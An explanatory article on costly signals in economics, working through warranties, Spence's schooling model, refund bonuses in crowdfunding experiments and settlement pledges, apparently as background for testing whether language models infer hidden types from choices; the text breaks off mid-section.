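# Costly signals and hidden types: testing whether language models learn from what others choose

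## What a costly signal is and what it takes to read one

In a signalling game, one party knows a private fact, such as the quality of a product, and makes a choice in public. The other party sees the choice and tries to infer the fact from it. Economists have studied these games since the 1970s, mostly to explain how markets work when sellers know more than buyers, and biologists use them to explain antlers and birdsong. Researchers now also use them to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer what someone knew from what that person chose.

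*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a survey of the theory, uses the sale of a second-hand car as its working example. The owner knows whether the car is good or bad, but the buyer does not, and the owner has no direct way to prove it. The owner can, however, offer a warranty, a promise to pay for all repairs over the next few months. The buyer must then decide what to infer from the offer.

Suppose a good car has a 5% chance of breaking down during a three-month warranty, a bad car has a 50% chance, and a repair costs $1,000. The warranty then costs the owner of a good car $50 on average and the owner of a bad car $500. If buyers pay $300 more for a car with a warranty, the owner of a good car gains $250 on average by offering one, while the owner of a bad car loses $200. So only owners of good cars should offer a warranty, and a buyer who works this out can take the offer as strong evidence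 of quality without inspecting the car.

A buyer who draws no conclusion from the warranty offer may still like the warranty as insurance. If half of all cars are bad, the free repairs look worth $275 on average to that buyer. A buyer who infers from the offer that the car is good values the repairs at only $50, since a good car rarely needs them, so most of the extra $300 is payment for the better car.

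### Types, odds and updating

In this situation, which economists call asymmetric information, the sender (the owner) knows something that matters to the receiver (the buyer). What the sender knows is called the sender's type, which here is whether the car is good or bad. The sender chooses an action, and the receiver sees the action but not the type, and then decides. The warranty is a costly signal, meaning an action that reveals something about the type because it costs more, or is riskier, for one type than for another.

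Before seeing the action the receiver gives each type some probability, the prior. Afterwards the receiver should hold a revised probability, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often one type takes the action than the other. Real owners' choices don't reveal their type as reliably as in the example above, so suppose that 90% of owners of good cars offer a warranty and so do 30% of owners of bad cars, perhaps because they misjudge their own car. The ratio is three. A buyer who starts at even odds should move to three to one, a 75% chance that the car is good. If only one car in five is good, the prior odds are one to four. The offer is equally strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to three to four, a chance of about 43%, so the buyer should still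 expect a bad car.

Not making an offer is also informative. With the same figures, 10% of good-car owners and 70% of bad-car owners offer nothing. That is a ratio of one to seven, so a buyer who began at even odds should now give the car one chance in eight of being good. If both types make the offer equally often, the ratio is one and the buyer should not update, however generous the terms.

### Schooling as a signal

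The economic literature on signalling goes back to Spence's (1973) model of schooling in *Job Market Signaling*. In the model, low-type workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and high-type workers produce 2. Employers cannot tell the types apart when they hire, so they pay what they expect an applicant to produce. Schooling does not raise a worker's output, but it costs the low type e and the high type e/2 in money, time and effort.

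Suppose employers believe that anyone with this much schooling is a high type, worth a wage of 2, and that anyone without it is a low type, worth 1. A low-type worker nets 2 − e with the schooling and 1 without it, and so skips it if e is more than 1. A high-type worker nets 2 − e/2 with the schooling and 1 without it, and so gets it if e is less than 2. When e is between 1 and 2, only high types get the schooling. At e = 1.5, for instance, a low type would net 0.5 with schooling, while a high type nets 1.25. The employers' belief is then right and they have no reason to drop it, which is why Spence calls such beliefs "self-confirming".

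If schooling costs e for both types, it no longer separates them. Each worker compares 2 − e with 1, so they all make the same decision. At e = 1.5 nobody studies, and at e = 0.5 everybody does. An informative action therefore needs a cost that differs between the types, not just a high cost, and even a difference may not be enough. Spence points out that if schooling came only in blocks of one unit or three, no level would sort the workers, because three units would cost the high type more than the rise in wages, while the low type could copy one unit at no loss.

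Cheap talk is a message that costs the sender nothing and doesn't commit the sender to anything. When a car's seller says "this car runs beautifully", the buyer should learn little, because the seller of a bad car could say the same thing just as easily. Cheap talk can still be worth believing when the sender and receiver want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go. It is less reliable when the sender would gain from misleading the receiver, as a car seller usually would.

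### Separating, pooling and hybrid equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the receiver's beliefs fit what the senders do. In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so the receiver can infer a sender's type from the action. The schooling example has a separating equilibrium with e between 1 and 2.

In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the receiver is left with the prior. This can happen whether everyone skips school or everyone attends. Suppose half the workers are low types, employers treat anyone without schooling as a low type, and e is 0.4. A schooled worker earns the average wage, 1.5, which leaves a low type with 1.1 after the cost of schooling, more than the 1 they would get without it. Everyone therefore attends, and employers learn nothing from a diploma. An employer who concluded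 "high type" from one would be over-reading, which is as much a mistake as missing a signal.

A hybrid equilibrium lies in between, with the two types' choices partly overlapping. Suppose the split is still even, e is 0.8, and every high type studies but only one low type in four does. The likelihood ratio for schooling is then four, so seeing it raises employers' estimate of the chance of a high type from 50% to 80%, and they pay 1.8. A low type nets 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 from studying, the same as from not studying, and has no reason to change. A high type nets 1.4 and so prefers to study.

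Theorists disagree about which of these patterns a receiver should expect, and Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets out the dispute using Spence's numbers. Suppose only 10% of workers are low types and nobody studies, so the wage is 1.9. One applicant then gets a little schooling, e = 0.15. Even at the top wage of 2, a low type would net only 1.85 from this, less than the 1.9 it gets without schooling, while a high type would net 1.925. Under a widely used rule, the intuitive criterion, the employer therefore concludes that the applicant is a high type, and this rule always excludes pooling. Joseph Stiglitz objected that the reasoning stops too early. If all the high types get schooling, the workers without it are visibly low types and earn 1, so they would do better to copy the schooling, which would then no longer distinguish the two types. Zeng's own rule selects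 the pattern that leaves high types best off, which is separation when more than half the workers are low types and pooling otherwise.

The dispute matters for experiments because Bayes' rule gives a single right answer only once the researcher has fixed how often each type takes the action. They can do that by stating the frequencies, by designing the payoffs so that they clearly favor one pattern of behavior, or by counting how often human senders of each type took the action. Without one of these, a subject who seems not to update may just expect a different equilibrium.

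### What the receiver has to do

Reading a costly signal takes four steps.

1. See that the action costs the types differently. The buyer has to notice that a promise of free repairs is a small burden for the owner of a good car and a heavy one for the owner of a bad car.
2. Predict which type would take it. This means looking at the offer from the sender's side, including what the sender hopes to earn by it.
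3. Update the probability, starting from the prior and moving in the right direction by about the right amount.
4. Act on the new probability, which may mean paying more, buying when one would otherwise have walked away, or still refusing because the prior was so poor.

A receiver can go wrong at any of these steps. One may know that repairs cost the owner of a bad car more, but fail to consider what that owner would therefore do. Economists use the term "cursedness" for underestimating how much other people's actions depend on what they privately know. Another receiver may predict the senders correctly but get the arithmetic wrong, or state a posterior of 75% and then decide as if it were 50%.

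The final choice alone is poor evidence of which of these happened. A buyer who refuses the car may have failed at any step, and one who buys it may simply like warranties and have inferred nothing from the offer. When a subject fails the test, it makes sense to check the steps in order, because each needs the result of the one before. There is little point in checking a subject's arithmetic if the subject never saw that the offer was informative.

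### A signal that lost its value

Job applications show what happens when a costly signal becomes easy to send. On Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short digital jobs, applicants send a price and a brief written proposal. Employers get around 60 of these within a few minutes, according to Anaïs Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so anything that helps sort them is useful. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined some 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The study used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

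Before ChatGPT, proposals that workers spent more time on tended to score higher, and those workers were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances with employers as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. By 2024 that had fallen to about $15, and the scores no longer predicted good work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time.

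The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a well-fitted proposal from a poor one, but the difference no longer depended on the worker. In the terms used above, the likelihood ratio had moved towards one. The employers seem to have noticed, which suggests that people can unlearn a signal as well as learn it, though these employers had months of experience that a subject in a one-off experiment lacks.

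To estimate the loss, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed all written signals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These estimates are for a complete collapse of the signal, and the $15 that remained in the real market suggests the collapse was not quite complete.

Other work broadly agrees. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that the AI tool made cover letters much better tailored, with suggestive evidence that it helped its users get callbacks. So an individual applicant may gain from a tool that makes everyone's letters less informative. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not win them more interviews, and likewise concludes that the letters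 became less informative. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) add an important qualification in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, where their model shows that applicants' access to AI can either raise or lower an evaluator's mistakes. That fits Spence's condition, which concerns the gap in cost between the types. A tool that makes writing easier for everyone could narrow that gap, or conceivably widen it.

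### Why researchers run these games on language models

Social scientists would like to use language models in place of human subjects because they are quick and cheap, and in simple experiments this often works. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, cite one large effort that reproduced about three-quarters of 156 psychology and management experiments. They argue that the models do worse when a participant has to form beliefs by watching what others do, which is most of what players do in a signalling game. In one of their own tests, a model calculated the expected value of a purchase but ignored what earlier buyers had done.

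Signalling games also have two benchmarks that most tests of social reasoning lack. The first is the correct posterior, which an experimenter can calculate once the senders' behaviour is fixed and use to measure how far off an answer is and in which direction. The second is human behaviour, which economists have already recorded for several of these games, including one in which a fundraiser may promise backers a bonus if the campaign fails. The two benchmarks can differ because people often update less than Bayes' rule requires, so a model that calculates perfectly may be a poor substitute for a human subject. Even if a model matches the human average, it may be making the same mistakes as people or different ones that produce the same average.

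## How a refund bonus can reveal a project's quality

A crowdfunding campaign asks many people for small sums towards one project. On Kickstarter, a large site for such campaigns, the project's creator sets a target and a deadline, and the site collects the pledges only if they reach the target in time. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* defends this rule as protection for both creators and backers. With a refund bonus, the creator also promises to pay each backer a bonus if the campaign misses its target.

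Economists first proposed the bonus to get people to pledge at all. The idea that backers could also learn something about the project from it came later.

### Two reasons a good project can fail

The all-or-nothing rule saves backers from paying for a project that hasn't raised enough money to be finished, but it gives them no reason to expect that others will pledge. Someone who thinks the campaign will fail has little reason to pledge, and if enough people think so, it does fail. This coordination problem can stop a project that every backer would have been glad to pay for. EBSCO puts Kickstarter's success rate at 41%, though that figure doesn't distinguish good projects that failed to attract enough backers from bad ones that deserved to fail.

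The other problem is hidden quality. Reaching the target proves that enough people were willing to pay, but a misleading video may have persuaded them. For *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, Mollick surveyed 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never delivered what they had promised, with few signs at the time of funding of which ones would fail. A backer with $50 at stake won't check the creator's accounts and record as a bank would before lending, so they mostly have to rely on what the creator chooses to show.

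### Paying people when a campaign fails

The refund bonus began as an answer to the coordination problem. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town on a flood plain that needs a dike six feet high. A resident who helps build it gets a payoff of 900 if the others help too. A resident who stays at home while the others build it gets 950, and one who works alone on a dike that is never finished loses 100. Each resident does better by staying at home whether or not the others help, so nobody builds the dike.

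Now the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone signs up, so residents can no longer free-ride or waste effort. Everyone signing up is now an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing up, because a resident who expects even one neighbor to stay away gains nothing by signing. If walking to the town hall takes a little trouble, residents who expect this will stay at home, and the work won't start, as they expected.

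Tabarrok's solution is to pay people who sign up for a project if it fails. An entrepreneur offers every resident the same contract. If they all accept, each pays S and gets a dike worth V, which is slightly more than S. If anyone refuses, the entrepreneur pays F to each resident who accepted. Accepting therefore earns V − S if all the others accept and F if they don't, while refusing earns nothing either way. This makes accepting a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Everyone accepts, so the entrepreneur never has to pay F. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which prevents the bank run that would have made the promise expensive. Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents the contract as a challenge to Paul Samuelson's 1954 conclusion that no decentralized system of prices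 could pay for goods like the dike efficiently.

The bonus costs nothing here because the entrepreneur knows what the dike is worth to each resident. Tabarrok also analyzes a version in which residents' valuations are private. If these are spread evenly between zero and one and the group is large, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, and the entrepreneur has to pay the bonus when it fails. When failure is possible, offering a bonus is a bet on the campaign's success, so the offer can reveal something about what the entrepreneur knows.

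For the next two decades, though, research focused mostly on coordination. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, made each person's bonus proportional to their pledge and showed that competition for bonuses then raises total pledges to the target. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested this kind of bonus on groups of ten students, who had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth more than that to the group. Projects reached the target 43.5% of the time without a bonus, 60.5% with a 20% bonus on all pledges, and 67.0% with the bonus only on pledges made in the first minute. Failed campaigns missed the target by an average of 86 dollars without a bonus, 29 with the bonus on all pledges, and 50 with the bonus on early pledges.

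The latest experiment, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), applies the same idea to owners who hold out for a better price when a buyer needs several of them to sell. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed to sell.

In these experiments the researchers set the terms, so a bonus couldn't reveal anything about the fundraiser. *Threshold Implementation with Refund Bonuses in Decentralized Financial Markets* notes that the earlier papers likewise did not model the entrepreneur's choice of contract.

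### When the entrepreneur decides whether to offer it

In *Signaling Quality* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2025), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas give the entrepreneur that choice. Their argument resembles the one about the used-car warranty. An entrepreneur who expects the campaign to succeed can promise the bonus without expecting to pay it, while one with a weak project is more likely to owe it. The entrepreneur is the sender, the quality of the project is the type, and the investors are the receivers.

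The model has N investors, each with one unit of capital, and a project needs at least C of them to invest. A good project returns θG to each investor, a bad one returns θB, and a safe alternative pays an amount between the two. If the project is funded, the entrepreneur keeps πG − θG per investor when it is good and πB − θB when it is bad. Each investor also has a private hint about the project's quality, which is right with probability α. A good project therefore looks good to αN investors, and a bad one looks good to only (1 − α)N.

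Without a bonus, this market can collapse. Cason and colleagues give an example in which three of ten investors must invest for a project to be funded. A good project returns 1, a bad one −1 and the safe option 0.5. If the hints are right 70% of the time, some investment is still possible. At 60%, nobody invests, because bad projects would be funded too often to make investing worthwhile.

With a bonus, only investors with a favorable hint consider investing, and each does so with some probability σ. Let p(n, m, σ) be the probability that exactly n out of m such investors go ahead. Write Hit(m) for the sum of n × p(n, m, σ) over every n from C to m, which is the average number of investors, counting only campaigns that reach the target. Write Miss(m) for the same sum over n from 1 to C − 1, which counts only campaigns that fall short. If the bonus is b, the entrepreneur's expected profit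 from offering it is:

good project: (πG − θG) × Hit(αN) − b × Miss(αN)

bad project: (πB − θB) × Hit((1 − α)N) − b × Miss((1 − α)N)

The first part of each line is the income from success and the second is the expected cost of the bonus. In the example with 60% hints, a good project looks good to six investors and a bad one looks good to four. If each of these investors invests with probability one half, the good project reaches its target 66% of the time and the bad one 31%. The good project's owner owes 0.56 bonuses on average and the bad project's owner owes 1.00, so the same promise costs the bad type almost twice as much.

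The bonus is more expensive for bad projects than for good ones only when investors are fairly willing to invest, a condition that Cason and colleagues don't state. A bad project is always more likely to fail, but a campaign that attracts nobody owes no bonuses. If each investor with a favorable hint goes ahead only one time in ten, the good project owes 0.55 bonuses on average and the bad one 0.39, because the good project attracts more people without reaching its target.

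In Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses*, Tabarrok explains why good projects can't remain the only ones to offer a bonus. If a bonus proved that a project was good, investors would fund every project that offered one. Entrepreneurs with bad projects could then offer bonuses too, with little fear of having to pay them. But if they all did so, investors would learn nothing from a bonus and the market would collapse again.

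The remaining possibility is a hybrid equilibrium, in which entrepreneurs with good projects always offer the bonus and those with bad projects sometimes do. Entrepreneurs with bad projects must offer it just often enough that investors are indifferent between investing and staying out, and investors must invest just often enough that these entrepreneurs are indifferent about offering it. Cason and colleagues prove that, in a market that would collapse without bonuses, such an equilibrium exists and is the only one in which anybody invests.

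### The laboratory game

The experiment uses a reduced version of the model with four players, two "inventors" and two "investors". Each inventor has one invention, which is good with probability 3/7 (0.4286) and bad otherwise. The inventor learns which it is, but the investors don't. If the invention is bad, each investor has a separate 25% chance of getting a negative report. Good inventions never produce a report, so a report proves that the invention is bad.

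Each investor has $1 available for each invention, and both must invest for it to go ahead. The amounts below include the original dollar.

| What happens to an investor's $1 | Good invention | Bad invention |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps it in the safe option | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Both investors invest | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| Only this investor invests, no bonus | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Only this investor invests, with bonus | $2.00 | $2.00 |

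As gains on the original dollar, a successful good invention pays $3, a successful bad one loses $1, and the safe option pays $1.50.

Inventors start each round with $1.50 and earn another $2 if both investors invest, whatever the project's quality. An inventor who has offered the bonus pays $1 if exactly one investor invests, and nothing if neither does.

The $2 doesn't depend on quality, so only the negative reports make the bonus riskier for one type than for the other. If the invention is bad, a report can deter one investor while the other, who has seen no report, invests and collects the bonus. Without the reports, both types would face the same costs and the same chances of success, and by Spence's condition the bonus would give an investor no reason to update. To interpret the bonus correctly, an investor therefore has to consider what the other investor may have seen, which takes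 a longer chain of reasoning than the car buyer's.

The bonus is also weaker here than in Tabarrok's contract. A lone investor who collects it ends up with $2.00, 50 cents less than the safe option pays. Investing is therefore not a dominant strategy, and an investor who expects the other to stay out should stay out too.

### Working out what the bonus is worth knowing

Take an investor who has received no negative report. All good inventions and three-quarters of bad ones produce no report, and since 3/7 equals 4/7 × 3/4, the two cases are equally likely. The investor should give the invention a probability of 1/2 of being good. (Cason and colleagues picked the odd-looking prior so that they could tell subjects exactly this.)

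If an invention is equally likely to be good or bad and is sure to go ahead, a dollar invested in it is worth half of $4, or $2.00, so the investor should choose the safe option, which is worth $2.50. If inventors offer the bonus twice as often when their invention is good as when it is bad, the likelihood ratio is two. Seeing the bonus then raises the odds of a good invention from one-to-one to two-to-one, which is a probability of 2/3. The same investment is now worth two-thirds of $4, about $2.67, and the investor should choose it over the safe option. If chance had assigned the bonus instead, the ratio would be one, the probability would stay at 1/2, and the investment would still be worth $2.00, so the investor should keep the safe option.

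That calculation takes the other investor's dollar for granted. Suppose instead that the other investor goes ahead with probability σ if no negative report arrives, and never after one. If μ is the probability that the invention is good, an investment with a bonus is worth on average:

$2 + σ × ($3.50 × μ − $1.50)

At μ = 1/2 this is never more than $2.25, so an investor who has learned nothing from the bonus should always stay out. At μ = 2/3 it can be as much as $2.83, but it passes $2.50 only if σ is above 60%. An investor therefore needs some confidence that the other investor will also read the bonus as good news. An investor who makes the right inference may still refuse to invest because they doubt that the other has made it.

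The inventor's payoff depends on the same probability. These are the average costs and profits from offering the bonus, excluding the $1.50 that inventors have anyway.

| Chance that an investor with no negative report invests | Bonus cost, good | Bonus cost, bad | Profit, good | Profit, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.47 | $0.00 | −$0.19 |
| 67% | $0.44 | $0.50 | $0.44 | $0.00 |
| 80% | $0.32 | $0.48 | $0.96 | $0.24 |
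| 100% | $0.00 | $0.38 | $2.00 | $0.75 |

The bottom row shows why full separation fails. If investors trusted the bonus completely, an inventor with a bad invention would make 75 cents on average by offering it. The hybrid equilibrium is at σ = 2/3 (about 67%), where that inventor breaks even. Inventors with bad inventions then offer the bonus 5/9 of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and a posterior of 9/14, about 64%. With these values, the formula gives investing a value of exactly $2.50, the same as not investing.

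In this equilibrium, the bonus costs the bad type only about six cents more than the good type. Their incomes differ much more: the good invention brings in 89 cents on average and the bad one 50. So a subject who compared only the expected bonus payouts would find the bonus barely informative and miss that a good invention gives its owner a much better chance of winning the bet.

### Separating the money from the message

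An investor may want the bonus without inferring anything from it, like the car buyer who values a warranty only as insurance. Suppose an investor thinks the invention is as likely to be good as bad, and that the other investor goes ahead half the time when not warned off. Investing is then worth about $1.56 without a bonus and $2.13 with one. Both are less than the $2.50 from not investing, but investing with the bonus is a much smaller mistake, so people who choose a little carelessly will make it more often. An investor may also expect the bonus to tempt the other investor, which makes investing look safer.

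Cason and colleagues ran two versions of the game to separate this effect from inference. In the endogenous bonus condition, inventors learn the quality of their invention and then choose whether to offer the bonus. In the random bonus condition, each invention has a 50% chance of carrying a bonus regardless of its quality, and subjects know this from the instructions. The bonus pays investors the same amount on the same terms in both conditions. Only a bonus the inventor chose carries information about quality, so the key comparison is investment in inventions with a bonus across the two conditions.

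A control group with no bonuses would have been much less useful, because any difference would have combined the appeal of the money with the effect of the signal. Bonuses were about equally common in the two conditions, at 48.8% of inventions when inventors chose and 50% by design when bonuses were assigned at random. A commitment that costs the sender but pays the receiver nothing could remove the appeal of the money more directly, but this experiment did not include one.

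### What people did

The subjects were 168 students at Purdue University, in 14 groups of 12. Eight groups played with endogenous bonuses and six with random ones. Everyone first played 20 rounds without bonuses to learn the game, then 40 rounds with them. The software drew new sets of four players from each group every round, and subjects spent half their time as inventors and half as investors. They earned about $25 on average, most of it from a few rounds that the experimenters picked at random.

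When inventors could choose whether to offer the bonus, they offered it for 70% of good inventions and 31% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This is slightly higher than the two-to-one ratio in the worked example. An investor with no negative report should have put the chance of a good invention at about 70% after seeing a bonus and about 30% after seeing none.

| | Endogenous bonus | Random bonus |
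|---|---|---|
| Investors who invest when they see a bonus | 79.1% | 59.4% |
| Investors who invest when they see no bonus | 23.4% | 24.5% |
| Good inventions that get funding | 45.9% | 17.5% |
| Good inventions with a bonus that get funding | 61.6% | 29.2% |
| Bad inventions that get funding | 12.7% | 13.5% |

The investment rates exclude investors who received a negative report. Those investors almost never invested (17 times in 1,421), so subjects understood that part of the game.

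In the endogenous condition, a bonus raised investment by about 56 percentage points, from 23% to 79%. A random bonus, which carried no information, raised it by 35 points, to 59%. Only the difference between 79% and 59%, about 20 points, could reflect information people inferred from the bonus. That difference is statistically solid, with almost no overlap between the groups in the two conditions, but it is only a little over a third of the effect that would have been attributed to inference without the random bonus for comparison.

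A 20-point difference in how often people invest has a large effect on funding, because an invention needs both investors. If two people each invest 59% of the time, both do so about 35% of the time, and at 79% this rises to about 63%. Good inventions were funded more than two and a half times as often in the endogenous condition as in the random-bonus condition, and each of the eight endogenous groups funded more of them than any of the six random-bonus groups did. Bad inventions were funded about equally often in both conditions.

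Part of the rise for good inventions occurred because more of them carried a bonus, which investors like even when it is assigned at random. Inventors offered the bonus for 70% of good inventions, while chance gave it to only half. If investors had treated chosen bonuses exactly as they treated random ones, the funding rate for good inventions would still have risen from 17.5% to about 22%. The rest of the increase, to 45.9%, came from investors responding more strongly to bonuses that inventors had chosen to offer. The overall funding rate is therefore a less direct test of inference than the investment rate, because it also depends on what inventors do.

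### How much inference the human result shows

Investors in the random condition should never have invested, unless they enjoyed the gamble itself. Those who backed an invention with a bonus earned $1.99 on average, when they could have had $2.50 by not investing. Cason and colleagues call the overinvestment "puzzling" but point out that it fits a model of noisy choice, in which people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Investing without a bonus left people with only about $1.20, and they did it less than half as often. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), an earlier laboratory test by Cason and Zubrickas, also found that people responded to bonuses roughly as predicted, with errors of this kind.

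Noisy choice can explain much of the response to a random bonus, but it less easily explains the extra 20 points for an endogenous bonus, since the payments were identical. The obvious explanation is that an endogenous bonus was better news about the invention. But subjects may not have worked this out by thinking about the inventors. Each subject was an investor in 20 of the 40 bonus rounds and saw the result every time. Investors who backed a bonus in the endogenous condition earned $2.86 on average, so a subject could have learned that backing a bonus was profitable without asking why. Investment in these inventions did rise over the rounds, though the trend was only marginally significant. Subjects had also been inventors themselves, which probably made the motives for offering a bonus easier to see.

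Investors' behavior when there was no bonus is also inconclusive. In the endogenous condition, a missing bonus lowered the chance of a good invention from 50% to about 30%, while in the random condition it left the chance at 50%. Yet investment was almost the same in the two conditions, at 23.4% and 24.5% respectively. Investors may have overlooked what a missing bonus implied. But investing without a bonus was already a bad idea at 50%, so even someone who noticed had no reason to act differently.

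The human benchmark is therefore good evidence that investors' choices came to reflect the information in the bonus, but weaker evidence about how this happened. This matters when comparing people with the language models that Kong and colleagues later tested in the same game.

### Why the signal was incomplete

Bad inventions carried a bonus 31% of the time, so a bonus did not prove quality. The theory predicts even more overlap, with bad inventions carrying a bonus 56% of the time. According to Cason and colleagues, earlier experiments with costly signals have often found incomplete signalling too. Inventors with bad inventions made $1.64 on average when they offered the bonus and $1.58 when they didn't. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, as one would expect if they were indifferent between offering the bonus and not.

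Inventors with *good* inventions withheld the bonus 30% of the time, which the theory does not predict. They earned $2.39 on average when they offered it and $1.65 when they didn't. Fear of losing a dollar may explain some of these decisions, and Cason and colleagues suggest that real entrepreneurs who are short of cash might hold back for a similar reason. They also mention that a generous bonus might show an entrepreneur's overconfidence more than the project's quality. Either a cash shortage or overconfidence would weaken the signal outside the laboratory, where fundraisers have so far used refund bonuses only sporadically.

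Overall funding rates were still close to the equilibrium predictions, at 45.9% against a predicted 44.4% for good inventions and 12.7% against 13.9% for bad ones, because two errors roughly cancelled out. Inventors offered the bonus less often than predicted, and investors who saw a bonus invested more often, 79% of the time rather than the predicted 67%. Given how the inventors behaved, an investor who cared only about average earnings would have done better to invest every time.

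The averages also obscure large differences between subjects. Nearly half the subjects in the endogenous condition invested at least 90% of the time when they saw a bonus, and few were close to the predicted 67%. As inventors, only about a quarter offered the bonus for more than 90% of their good inventions, and a substantial number offered it for less than 20% of their bad ones. A simulated subject who invested with 79% probability each time it saw a bonus would match the human average but behave like very few of the people in the experiment.

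## Separating what a commitment reveals from what it pays

A refund bonus both pays backers and informs them, which is why Cason and colleagues needed the random bonus for comparison. An experimenter can also separate these effects by sending the money to someone other than the receiver, so that the sender still risks losing it but the receiver can't gain from it.

### Who gets the money, and when

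In *No Pain, No Gain*, a review of how firms signal quality, Kirmani and Rao (2000) sort signals by when the firm loses money. A firm pays for advertising up front, whether or not its product is any good. A warranty or a money-back guarantee costs it money later, and mainly if the product disappoints. They also note whether buyers get anything from the signal besides information. Buyers get nothing else from an advertisement, but a warranty gives them free repairs, and some will abuse it.

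| Commitment | When the sender pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy advertising | Before any sale | Media companies |
| Warranty | When the product breaks | The buyer, as repairs |
| Money-back guarantee | When the buyer asks for a refund | The buyer |
| Refund bonus | When the campaign misses its target | The backers |
| Promise to double a court award | When the sender loses at trial | The plaintiff |
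| Pledge to donate | When the sender loses at trial | An unrelated fund |

Most of these payments either leave the receiver's payoff unchanged or make the sender's offer more attractive. The promise to double a court award instead makes refusing the offer more attractive. Warranties are the best-known of these signals. Michael Spence followed his schooling model with one of warranties in 1977. According to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Spence's model has many competing sellers, and those with better products offer larger warranties. Buyers who know this pattern can infer quality from the warranty terms.

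The signal depends on buyers making claims. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, written at the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding considers what happens when some don't. In the used car example, the warranty adds $300 to the price and costs the owner of a good car $50 and the owner of a bad one $500. If only half the buyers with a broken car claim, those costs fall to $25 and $250. The owner of a bad car then gains $50 by offering the warranty, so both types of owner offer it and buyers learn nothing from it.

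Paying the receiver can also work against the sender. In *Judgment-Contingent Commitments*, Lavie and Tabbach (2020) imagine a defendant who makes a low settlement offer and promises to double the plaintiff's award if the plaintiff refuses, goes to trial and wins. Only a defendant with a strong case would want to promise that, so the plaintiff has reason to settle for less. But the promise also makes a trial worth more to the plaintiff, who will want more money to settle. Lavie and Tabbach find that in ordinary cases the second effect makes the promise a bad deal for the defendant. The promise can help when a trial would cost the plaintiff more than the expected award. If the plaintiff expects to win 20 and would spend 40 on the trial, doubling the award only raises the trial's net value to zero, so the defendant can still offer nothing.

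A plaintiff who infers nothing from a pledge to a third party has no financial reason to respond to it, so this kind of commitment is the cleanest for testing inference.

### The pledge experiment

*Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) tested such a pledge on 2,041 people in a dispute over a defective phone. The defendant, who sold the phone, knows whether they owe 150 points or 50 in damages. The plaintiff, who bought it, knows only that two in three defendants are the high-damage type, who owe 150. The defendant makes a single settlement offer. If the plaintiff accepts, the defendant pays that amount. If not, they go to trial, which costs each of them 30 points and always ends with the defendant paying the full damages.

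In some groups the defendant could attach a pledge to the offer. A defendant who pledged and went to trial had to pay the amount owed a second time, to a research fund with no part in the dispute. The pledge raised the cost of a trial from 180 points to 330 for the high-damage type and from 80 to 130 for the low-damage type. The plaintiff still collected 150 or 50 at trial and paid 30.

For the plaintiff, then, a trial is worth 120 points against the high-damage type and 20 against the low-damage type. If μ is the probability of facing the high-damage type, a trial is worth on average:

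20 + 100 × μ

At the prior of 2/3, the expected value of a trial is 86.67 points, and a plaintiff who cares only about money should refuse anything less. If a pledge proves that the defendant is the low-damage type, a trial is worth 20, and the plaintiff should accept anything more. The plaintiff should therefore refuse an offer of 50 at the prior but accept it after a convincing pledge. Even an inconclusive pledge can be enough, because it only has to bring μ down to 30%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 4.7 in favor of the low-damage type.

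If the pledge doubled the plaintiff's own award instead, these numbers would be much harder to interpret. A trial would be worth 70 points to a plaintiff who took the pledge as proof of the low-damage type, and about 203 to one who inferred nothing from it. Both would have reason to refuse an offer of 50, so a refusal wouldn't show which inference the plaintiff had made.

### Programs as partners

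Guerra and colleagues had each participant play against a computer program, as either the plaintiff, the low-damage defendant or the high-damage defendant. The pledge was available in three of the six groups. Everyone played 12 rounds after three practice rounds.

Programs played the defendants mainly to keep social motives out, since a program has no earnings for a plaintiff to protect or reduce. In bargaining experiments, people often turn down a small share of the money because it seems unfair, even though refusing leaves them with less. A plaintiff facing a human defendant might similarly go to trial to punish a stingy offer, or settle so that a defendant who had made the pledge avoids a heavy loss. The pledge would not change the plaintiff's own payoff, but it would still affect someone the plaintiff might care about.

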